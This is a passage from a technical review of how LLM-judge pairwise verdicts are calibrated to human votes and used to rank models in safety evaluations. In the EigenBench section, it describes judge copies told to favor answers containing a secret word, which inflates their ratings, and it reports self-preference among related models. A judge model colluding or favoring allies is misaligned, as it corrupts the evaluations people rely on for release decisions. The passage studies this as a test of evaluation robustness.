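The estimate from the judge alone looks precise because its standard error ignores the judge's bias. Correcting with λ = 1 removes the bias but adds so much noise that the human votes alone would be better. With the best λ, the 500 human votes give about the same precision as 570 would without the judge. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of pairs, the same 500 votes would be as precise as nearly 1,200. Judges on open-ended prompts are often closer to the first judge than to the 90% one. The Llama 3 8B judge in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 62.9% of the time.

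Chatzi and colleagues then turn the corrected win rates into a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. Because the ranges have to hold for all models at once, two win rates must differ by about 4.6 standard errors to count as clearly different, given 12 models and 95% confidence. In the limit of many human votes, the chance that every range contains the true rank is at least 95%.

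They tested the method on 12 models from Chatbot Arena, using human votes for 990 of 6,336 comparisons. The reference was the set of rank ranges based on human votes for all 6,336. GPT-4's verdicts alone gave narrow ranges that were often wrong. The most likely rank differed from the reference for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After correction, it differed for 3. Corrected ranges based on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus were also better than those based on the 990 human votes alone, but corrected ranges based on GPT-3.5 were not.

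The guarantee requires the labeled pairs to be a random sample of the comparisons that matter. If people label only the pairs on which judges disagree, the measured error won't match the judge's average error, and the evaluator has to reweight the sample. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* notes that researchers have applied the same correction to Bradley-Terry scores. But Chatzi and colleagues point out that the resulting intervals were wide and overlapped.

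### DIAL's combination of many judges and few people

DIAL, the method by Cai and colleagues that estimates position bias from swapped pairs, also calibrates a panel of judges to human votes. It first estimates a separate set of scores for each judge, with position bias removed. It then splits these scores into a consensus and one or more patterns of disagreement. For example, some judges might favor cautious models while others favor creative ones.

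Fitting human scores for N items ordinarily takes N − 1 free parameters. DIAL assumes that the human scores are a weighted sum of d patterns found in the judges' scores, so it estimates only d weights from human votes. If the consensus is the only pattern, d is 1 and the human votes set only the scale, as in rescaling.

Each free number costs about 1/(2n) in expected log loss when the evaluator has n human votes. Let Δ be the extra log loss that remains because no combination of the d patterns matches people exactly. The expected excess loss is then about

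(N − 1)/(2n) for free scores, and Δ + d/(2n) for scores tied to the judges

Tying the scores to the judges is therefore better as long as

nΔ < (N − 1 − d)/2

With 20 models and one pattern, the right-hand side is 9. If the judges' common error raises log loss by 0.01, using their consensus improves the scores until there are about 900 human votes. After that, the human votes alone give better scores, because more votes reduce the error from estimating free parameters but don't change Δ.

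An evaluator doesn't know Δ, so DIAL can also settle on a compromise. It minimizes

(average loss on human votes) + λ × (average loss on judges' verdicts)

This λ is different from the one in prediction-powered ranking. At λ = 0, DIAL uses only human votes. At the other extreme, it fits the judges first and uses human votes only for the d weights. In between, human votes can also change the consensus. DIAL tries both extremes and seven values in between, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated loss on a human vote left out of the fit. A formula approximates this loss, so no human votes have to be set aside to choose λ. It adds a penalty for flexibility to the loss on the human votes, and the penalty is roughly the number of parameters that those votes have to determine, divided by n.

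Cai and colleagues collected verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. Eighteen were open-weight models, and the other three were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4.1 nano.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Human votes, without ties | Judges' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 20 | 5,430 | 321,668 |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 842 | 49,172 |
| PandaLM | 5 | 842 | 39,324 |

The judges gave just over 410,000 verdicts. The compared models are old, and some are so unequal that parts of the ranking are easy to get right. The analysis also leaves out ties, which made up 30% of the human labels on Chatbot Arena.

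DIAL helped most when human votes were scarce. On Chatbot Arena, human votes alone did not reliably give finite scores until there were 800, but DIAL needed far fewer to produce rankings that agreed well with held-out votes. In a simulation with 10 items in which the judges' consensus was exactly right, fixing the consensus first cut the excess loss by a factor of 8 to 14 and raised the Kendall correlation with the true ranking from 0.75 to 0.98 when there were 200 human votes or fewer.

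With all 21 judges, the compromise was hardly better than fixing the consensus. It helped when judges' verdicts were scarce or unreliable. In a test on Chatbot Arena with only 2,000 verdicts from the judges, the fixed consensus barely improved with more human votes, while the compromise kept improving. The compromise also held up better after the researchers added artificial judges that reversed other judges' verdicts, though its results were erratic when there were many artificial judges.

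In another simulation, human preferences differed from the consensus. The fixed consensus then had an excess loss of about 0.04 regardless of the number of human votes. By the inequality above, about 100 votes would be enough for human-only scores to do better. Adding the judges' main pattern of disagreement solved the problem, but only because the simulated human preferences lay along that pattern. If all judges make the same mistake, their disagreements can't reveal it, and only the human votes can correct it.

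An evaluator can test for such a mistake by fitting the human votes twice, once with free scores and once with scores tied to the judges. If the judges' patterns are adequate, twice the difference in total log loss should follow a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 − d degrees of freedom. On Chatbot Arena's non-English prompts, this test rejected the consensus fitted to the judges' verdicts on all prompts, in every split where it could be computed. When Cai and colleagues refitted the consensus to the verdicts on non-English prompts alone, the test never rejected it. The models ranked differently on non-English prompts, and pooling the languages had hidden this, so the judges probably weren't misjudging these responses.

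### How far to trust a single verdict

Good scores for whole models do not make individual verdicts reliable. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, measured how often the majority of a panel of 5 to 17 judges disagreed with the reference label. They also developed SCUR, a risk score for single verdicts that needs no human labels. It combines three warning signs:

- The panel as a whole has no clear preference.
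- A judge's stated probability is uncertain, or differs from what the other judges' answers imply.
- The probabilities change when the order or the instructions change.

SCUR converts each sign into a percentile and combines them so that one very high percentile is enough to raise the risk. The table compares SCUR with predictive entropy, which measures only how close the panel's average probability is to 50%.

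| Benchmark | Error, all verdicts | Error, safest half by entropy | Error, safest half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

The last two rows are imprecise because their test sets had only 83 and 40 items. The 23% on MMLU measures mistakes, since the questions have correct answers. The 34% on Chatbot Arena is not quite an error rate, because each label is one person's vote and two people there disagree about that often.

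SCUR improves only modestly on simple entropy, which already finds most of the safe verdicts. SCUR is more useful when judges agree for a bad reason. On one Chatbot Arena item, the panel unanimously contradicted the human vote, and SCUR flagged the item because the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. It would still miss a mistake that all the judges make in both orders.

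A judge's own confidence is a weaker signal of whether its verdict is right. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on the relevance of search results and found that Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. In about three quarters of the cases where a verdict changed with the order of the options, the judge was more than 95% confident both times. Repeating the question also has limits. Yagubyan's two judges each gave 50 verdicts per pair, and their majority verdicts still differed on 7 of 29 pairs.

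Risk scores are best used to decide which verdicts people should check. Dropping the risky verdicts before fitting a choice model removes mostly close comparisons, which makes the gaps between items look larger than they are.

### When people want different things

Every method so far treats human preference as one score per item. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that this misdescribes people who want different things from a model. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In every pair, 60% of votes go to the model earlier in the alphabet, so Bradley-Terry ranks a first and f last. Users who try the top three will find their favorite if they belong to the majority, but the other 40% would prefer f to all three.

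Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a population with the same pairwise percentages in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c, so the same top three suits it well. The additivity test detects a problem in both populations. If each model beats the next with 60% of the votes, Bradley-Terry implies that a beats f with 88%, but the actual figure is 60%. However, even unlimited pairwise votes could not distinguish the two populations if each person voted only once, so evaluators need several votes from each person.

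Their alternative is a ranking in which, for each k, no more than about 1/k of users prefer some lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In the first population, the top three fail this standard because 40% is more than a third. The researchers also used Chatbot Arena data to simulate users, with one group per prompt category for 20 categories. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five models when users within a group were very similar, and passed for every k when they were very diverse. Treating prompt categories as groups of people is a strong assumption, so the simulation does not show how many real users a leaderboard serves badly.

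Calibrating a judge to "human preference" therefore means calibrating it to a particular group of voters and the prompts they chose. Arena voters reward creativity, which doctors comparing medical answers might not. An evaluator should choose voters who match the people the result is about, record who cast each vote, and collect several votes per person. If the groups differ, each needs its own calibration. Methods like DIAL make this easier, since each group's votes only have to determine d weights instead of N − 1 scores.

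## Using the fitted scores in safety evaluation

Safety evaluators have used pairwise scores to rank models by how well they keep to a set of values, and to rank single responses by how much harm they could do. The biases described earlier affect both uses. Mistakes also matter more here, because a developer may rely on the result when deciding whether to release a model.

### Ranking models by a written set of values

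*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another against a "constitution", a written list of values. It tests constitutions for universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology. One of the eight criteria in the kindness constitution is that the judge should prefer actual caring to performative concern.

For each comparison, two models answer a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit without access to the constitution. A judge model writes a reflection on each answer, then, for each criterion, picks the better answer or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and if it picks a different answer each time, the researchers record a tie. The main ranking covers eight models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and uses about 30,000 comparisons on 1,000 questions for each constitution.

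The fit uses Davidson's model of ties, but the judges don't have to share one set of scores. Each model j has d numbers v_j, each judge i has d weights u_i, and judge i's score for model j is

s_ij = Σ_k u_ik v_jk, with k running from 1 to d

If d is 1, this is the earlier model with shared scores and one sensitivity per judge. If d equals the number of models, every judge can have its own scores. Held-out log loss was often lowest at that second setting, which suggests that judges differ in what they count as kind and not only in how strongly they react. With few models, though, d = 2 did almost as well.

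Chang and colleagues then compute T_ij, the fitted probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all N. The final scores t satisfy

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

so each judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. Suppose there are two models. The first would pick its own answer 70% of the time, and the second would pick the first one's answer 40% of the time. Then t_1 = 0.7 t_1 + 0.4 t_2, which gives 0.57 and 0.43, while a plain average of the judges would give 0.55 and 0.45. On the Elo scale, 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j), the two models get 1523 and 1473.

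This weighting assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness. It also gives models a reason to favor their allies. To test this, the researchers told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to use a secret word and to prefer answers containing it. These copies' ratings rose quickly as their number grew. Ordinary self-preference could have a milder effect. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favored a related model's answers by an excess of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings. The average excess was smallest for safety, at 1.7 points.

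On kindness, the ratings ran from 1551 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1435 for Llama 4 Maverick, so the top model's t was about twice the bottom one's. The researchers checked the method in several ways:

- Seven people, some of them authors, compared the same models on about 50 questions each. The average distance between two people's verdicts was 0.313, the same as between a person and a model.
- Fifteen models chose between one another's answers to graduate-level science questions without the answer key. The resulting ranking put 12 of 105 pairs of models in the wrong order.
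- Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1426 to 1573 after training on a constitution about being loving.

The check against people is hard to interpret. The average distance between people includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros, the average is 0.366, so the models look closer to people than people are to one another. But noise in a small sample inflates the distance between two people more than the distance between a person and a model with far more data. The science questions show that a consensus can track the truth when judges make different mistakes, but the consensus will be wrong if all the judges mistake flattery for kindness.

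The scores also depend on the test conditions. Grok 4 rose from fourth to second of five models, gaining 91 points, when the questions came from a different dataset. In another test, with five models under five system prompts, the prompts explained 79% of the variance in scores. A ranking by values therefore describes the models under the instructions and questions used in the test.

### Finding the most harmful completions

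Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, needed a collection of clearly harmful answers that models had really given, so that researchers could test ways of repairing those models. They used pairwise comparisons to decide which answers people should read:

1. They cut 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets to 15,314 usable ones.
2. Eight open-weight models answered every prompt, which produced 122,512 answers.
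3. WildGuard, a safety classifier, picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked.
4. For each model separately, a language-model judge saw random pairs of these answers, with their prompts, and chose the more harmful one. Its instructions stressed directness, completeness and practical usefulness.
5. The researchers read the 200 top-ranked answers for each model and kept 50, for a total of 400.

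Every answer took part in at least 50 comparisons, which makes roughly 160,000 in all. The researchers didn't fit all the verdicts together. They used the updating rule from chess, which changes an answer's rating R after each comparison:

R ← R + 40(y − p)

Here y is 1 if the judge found the answer more harmful and 0 if not, and p is the predicted probability that y is 1, given the current ratings. This rule gives recent comparisons more weight than old ones. With a step of 40, a rating keeps fluctuating by about 60 Elo points however many comparisons follow. A Bradley-Terry fit to 50 evenly matched comparisons has a standard error of about 49 points, which more data would reduce.

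That imprecision matters little here because it mainly affects which answers fall just inside or outside the top 200. The ranking reduced the number of answers to read from 6,380 to 1,600, and people made the final decision.

The evidence for the ranking is weak. Canesse and colleagues found that ratings settled after about 40 comparisons, but a biased judge's ratings would settle too. They don't name the judge or mention showing pairs in both orders. Telling the judge to value completeness also probably favors long answers. They found 92.6% agreement between WildGuard and people on 202 examples, but only on whether an answer was a refusal, not on how harmful it was.

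The ratings also cannot show which of the eight models is the most dangerous. No comparison links one model's answers to another's, so each model has its own scale.

### How an apology changes a safety verdict

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether superficial features change which response a judge rates as safer. Their 11 judges came from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. They used 2,303 human-labelled pairs of responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

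The researchers altered responses without changing how safe they were. One version added an apology and a refusal before an otherwise unchanged answer, so a response could decline to write ten tweets about a conspiracy theory and then provide all ten. Other versions added a fake source or a friendly offer of further help, or used more words for the same content.

The researchers ran two tests. In the copy test, the judge compared a response with an altered copy of it, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the copy's wins minus its losses, in percentage points. In the win-rate test, the judge compared responses from two models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they altered all its responses. In both tests, they averaged over the two orders of the responses. They measured position bias as the effect of swapping the responses, and a positive number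 means the judge favored the first slot.

| Judge | Apology, copy test | Longer wording, copy test | Apology, win rate | Longer wording, win rate | Position, win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 | +15 | −1 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −14 | +13 | −1 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −12 | +10 | −1 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +8 | +6 | 0 | +18 | 71% |
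| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | +8 | −8 | −1 | 0 | 62% |

A 15-point shift in win rate would put two equal models about 108 Elo points apart, almost the whole range of kindness ratings in *EigenBench*. A model that apologizes and then complies would look safer than one that just complies. An apology shifted nine of the 11 judges by more than 2 points. The fake source lowered win rates by up to 8 points, and the offer of help had almost no effect.

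The copy test exaggerates the apology's effect in real comparisons, since the apology is the only difference between the copies. For GPT-4 Turbo, +97 corresponds to a bonus of about 4 in log-odds if ties count as half-wins, while the 15-point shift corresponds to only about 0.6 for evenly matched models. Either most real pairs had very large score gaps, or the apology affected the judge's verdict less when the responses also differed in other ways. An evaluator who estimates a bias from altered copies should therefore check the correction on natural pairs before using it.

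Agreement with the human labels did not reveal these problems. Llama 3 70B agreed most often but strongly favored apologies, while Command R Plus ignored apologies and had one of the lowest agreement rates. If most safe responses in the labeled data contain an apology, a judge can match the labels by looking for apologies. Agreement also varied by subject. No single judge exceeded 59% agreement on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

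Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried majority votes. A panel of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because their position biases pointed in opposite directions, was more robust than the other panels and most single judges. Apologies and position still affected its verdicts. The researchers chose and tested this panel on the same data, so its advantage may be smaller on other data. The judges are also old, and the effect sizes may not carry over to current models, but the test is easy to repeat with any judge.

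### Safety verdicts on ordinary prompts

*PRIMEAPE* has judges compare responses to everyday requests on five criteria, including which response is less harmful. In the table, β is the order term estimated from the two slot counts, as in the section on position bias. This estimate is a rough average over twelve judges. The last two columns count ties as half.

| Criterion | First slot in both orders | Second slot in both orders | β | Verdict unchanged by swap | Judges prefer longer | People prefer longer |
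|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 17.9% | 2.9% | 0.91 | 61.9% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Naturalness | 13.2% | 8.6% | 0.21 | 65.5% | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| Truthfulness | 13.1% | 2.4% | 0.85 | 61.9% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Safety | 14.3% | 1.9% | 1.01 | 64.2% | 57.2% | 51.0% |
| Overall quality | 16.4% | 5.4% | 0.56 | 70.3% | 71.0% | 67.8% |

Position bias is strongest for safety by this estimate. The benchmark's own position score is slightly higher for relevance (0.20) than for safety (0.17), but that score counts ties as zero. The gap between judges and people in their preference for longer responses is 6.2 points on safety, close to the largest in the table. Safety is also the only criterion on which all twelve judges preferred longer responses more often than people did.

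These figures mostly describe how judges behave when human annotators see no difference in safety between two responses. The annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties, and the annotation guidelines excluded refusals. Judges declared ties much less often. When they picked a winner in a comparison that the annotators had called a tie on safety, they chose the longer response 68.5% of the time.

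A safety ranking built from such prompts could put the less safe model first. Suppose safety differs between models A and B in 5.4% of comparisons, and in all of these A is safer and the judge picks it. Suppose also that A's responses are always shorter. If the judge may not declare ties and picks the longer response in 68.5% of the remaining comparisons, A wins only 35% overall and ranks below B, and more data would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

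The length results of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant seem to show the opposite, since most of their judges were neutral about longer wording or disliked it. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used prompts about harmful subjects and kept the meaning fixed. A judge may rate a wordier version of a harmful answer as more harmful. On harmless requests, a longer response may contain more caveats, which a judge may treat as caution. So an evaluator cannot assume even the direction of length bias in safety verdicts.

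### Why refusals make length matter

A refusal may take one or two sentences, while an answer that complies with a harmful request can run for pages. Safer answers then tend to be shorter, so a judge that favors length is biased against refusals.

Suppose a refusal is 1.0 safer in score than its rival, and the rival is 2 standard deviations longer. The judge's length coefficient is 0.8 per standard deviation, T is 1 and the presentation order is balanced. Leaving out position effects, the log-odds for the refusal are

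1.0 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6

The judge therefore prefers the less safe answer 65% of the time. Without length bias, it would prefer the refusal 73% of the time. The length bias exactly offsets the preference for the refusal when the coefficient is 0.5. This example uses a strong bias. With the coefficient of 0.163 that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* reports for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the judge would still prefer the refusal 66% of the time.

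A length correction fitted without trusted labels wouldn't solve the problem, because it attributes the whole difference in apparent scores to length. Here it would leave the two responses tied. In a larger set where refusals still score higher, it could remove their lead.

Apologies have the opposite effect, because many refusals contain one. The net effect depends on the judge and on how the evaluated models phrase their refusals. An evaluator who rewrites responses at two lengths can separate the effects by also rewriting them with and without an apology, for both refusals and harmful answers.

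Reporting refusal rates separately is also useful, because a model that refuses everything could top a safety ranking, and readers could not tell why from the score alone.

### When verdicts are nearly unanimous

Safety comparisons can be very lopsided. Suppose an evaluator compares two careful models, A and C, only with a deliberately unsafe baseline, B. A beats B 99% of the time, and B beats C 2% of the time. Since odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted odds for A over C are

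(0.99/0.01) × (0.02/0.98) = 2.02

or a probability of 67%. If A beats B 99.5% of the time instead, the prediction rises to 80%. In 200 comparisons, the difference between 99% and 99.5% is a single verdict.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyze this sensitivity. For Bradley-Terry, their formula for how fast the prediction changes simplifies to

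change in p_AC per unit change in p_AB = p_AC(1 − p_AC) / [p_AB(1 − p_AB)]

In the example this is about 22, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the first probability moves the prediction by about 2.2 points. The denominator approaches zero as p_AB approaches 0 or 1. In one of their own examples, A's probability against B rises from 98.01% to 99.99%, and the prediction rises from 50% to 99.5%. (They print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

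Any smooth model based only on score differences can provably become arbitrarily sensitive in this way, so replacing Bradley-Terry doesn't remove the problem. The choice of model also matters. With Thurstone's normal noise, the two predictions for A over C are 61% and 70%, instead of 67% and 80% with Bradley-Terry.

Very high sensitivity is rare if all combinations of the two probabilities are equally likely. By their formula, a small change more than doubles in 7% of combinations and grows more than tenfold in only 0.3%. But an evaluator who compares careful models with an unsafe baseline will nearly always be working with those rare combinations.

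Xu and Kankanhalli also find that rankings of longer lists are less sensitive by this measure. This is only a weak reason to use lists, because the probability of one complete ranking is a product of several probabilities, so it is usually small and has less room to change.

Comparing A with C directly is better. With 200 verdicts on each pair, the indirect estimate of the log-odds for A over C has a standard error of about 0.87, so the rough 95% interval for A's win probability is 27% to 92%. About six direct verdicts would give the same precision. If direct comparisons are impossible, the evaluator should choose a baseline that wins a reasonable share of its comparisons, and show how the result changes when one or two verdicts flip.

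### What a relative score leaves out

Position and length corrections can make a ranking more accurate, but they cannot show whether any item is safe enough, because only differences between scores have meaning.

Scores can also rise without any improvement in safety. Suppose an evaluator centers scores at zero, and three models score 1, 0 and −1. Adding a fourth model 6 points below the middle one lowers the average to −1.5. Centering the scores again raises the original three to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, although their behavior is the same. A developer who required a score above 1 would now approve two of them instead of none.

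Another limitation of scores for whole models is that every verdict counts equally, however much is at stake. Suppose model Y gives a slightly more careful answer than model X on 99 prompts out of 100. On the last prompt, Y gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, while X refuses. The judge prefers Y 99% of the time, which puts Y about 800 Elo points ahead, but most people responsible for a release would choose X.

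Chang and colleagues state that their scores measure average-case alignment, which they contrast with research on rare but catastrophic failures. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue for reporting capability, behavior under attack and governance separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

Evaluators need to count rare failures directly. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of finding no failures. Finding none in 500 independent prompts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, which still allows up to about 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. Such a test should concentrate on prompts likely to cause severe failures, and the evaluator should report its failure rate separately from the ranking.

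### Anchoring the scale with responses of known severity

An evaluator can give the scores an absolute meaning by adding responses whose severity experts have already assessed. Kim and colleagues placed new texts on a scale by ranking them with anchor texts. For safety, the procedure could look like this:

1. Collect responses from harmless to severe, with many close to the limit of what is acceptable. Include short and long ones, with and without apologies, at every level of severity.
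2. Have experts label each as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Have the judge compare new responses with these anchors in both orders, and fit all the scores together.
4. Run a logistic regression of the experts' labels on the anchors' scores.

With higher scores meaning safer responses, the last step gives

P(acceptable) = σ(a + bs)

If a is −1 and b is 2, a response with a score of 0.5 has an even chance of being acceptable, and a new response with a score of 1.2 has an 80% chance. If the developer requires 95%, the score must be at least 1.97. Adding a constant to every score changes a but not these probabilities, so the decision no longer depends on where the scale starts. If every acceptable anchor scores above every unacceptable one, b has no finite estimate. The limit then lies in the gap between the two groups, and the evaluator needs more anchors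 there.

Anchors far from the limit aren't very useful, because a comparison provides little information when its outcome is nearly certain. A few extreme examples still help to check that the judge detects obvious harm.

Anchors don't remove the judge's biases. If the judge favors apologies and no anchor contains one, a harmful response that apologizes may score above the limit. The regression also averages over kinds of harm, so a limit set with toxic messages may be wrong for instructions about chemicals. Separate anchors for each kind of harm are safer.

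To evaluate a whole model, the evaluator should apply the limit to each response and count how many fall on the wrong side. Comparing the model with a reference model known to be safe isn't enough, because two models can have the same average score but very different rates of severe failure.

### The case for pairwise scores

Grading each response separately doesn't provide a safety threshold by itself either. A judge's 8 out of 10 means "safe enough" only after someone has checked responses with that grade. Both methods need trusted labels, and judges use grading scales inconsistently.

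Many safety decisions are also comparative. A developer may need to know whether a new version is worse than the old one, which of two system prompts prevents more harm, or which failures to fix first. If an earlier test has excluded unacceptable responses, a ranking can help developers choose among the rest. There may be no agreed threshold for qualities such as kindness, but people can still say which of two answers is kinder.

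*PatchBench* divided the work sensibly, although its ranking needed better checks. A classifier decided which answers were unsafe, pairwise comparisons ranked them, and people read the ones at the top. A ranking error could make the researchers miss a good example, but no answer could enter the benchmark without human review. Pairwise scores are riskier when they are the last step before a release.

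### A checklist for relying on the scores

An evaluator, or someone reviewing an evaluation, can check these conditions:

1. The conclusion is comparative and names its conditions, such as "A gave safer answers than B on these prompts, with this system prompt".
2. People see a difference in safety in a reasonable share of the pairs. The judge can answer "both safe" or "both harmful".
3. The judge saw the pairs in balanced orders, and the fit includes an order term for each judge.
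4. The evaluator added apologies and extra wording to real responses and measured how far the win rates moved. The reported lead is larger than those shifts.
5. The report gives refusal rates. Any length correction improved agreement with trusted labels on pairs that include refusals.
6. The judge compared the leading candidates directly, and the result doesn't depend on one or two verdicts against a much weaker baseline.
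7. The scores predict new verdicts on prompts left out of the fit, as well as safety experts' labels in each category of harm.
8. The confidence intervals treat the prompt as the independent unit, and the interval for the lead excludes zero.
9. The developers did not train the evaluated models on this judge's verdicts, and the judges have no stake in the ranking.
10. For any claim that a model is safe enough, there is a limit based on expert labels, a count of responses beyond it and an upper bound on the failure rate.
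11. People have read the responses that the judge ranked as most harmful, along with a random sample of the others.

If only the tenth condition fails, the ranking can still support a choice between models, but not a claim that the top-ranked model is safe to release. If the second or fourth fails, the scores may mainly reflect style, and the evaluator should change the prompts or the judge before collecting more verdicts.
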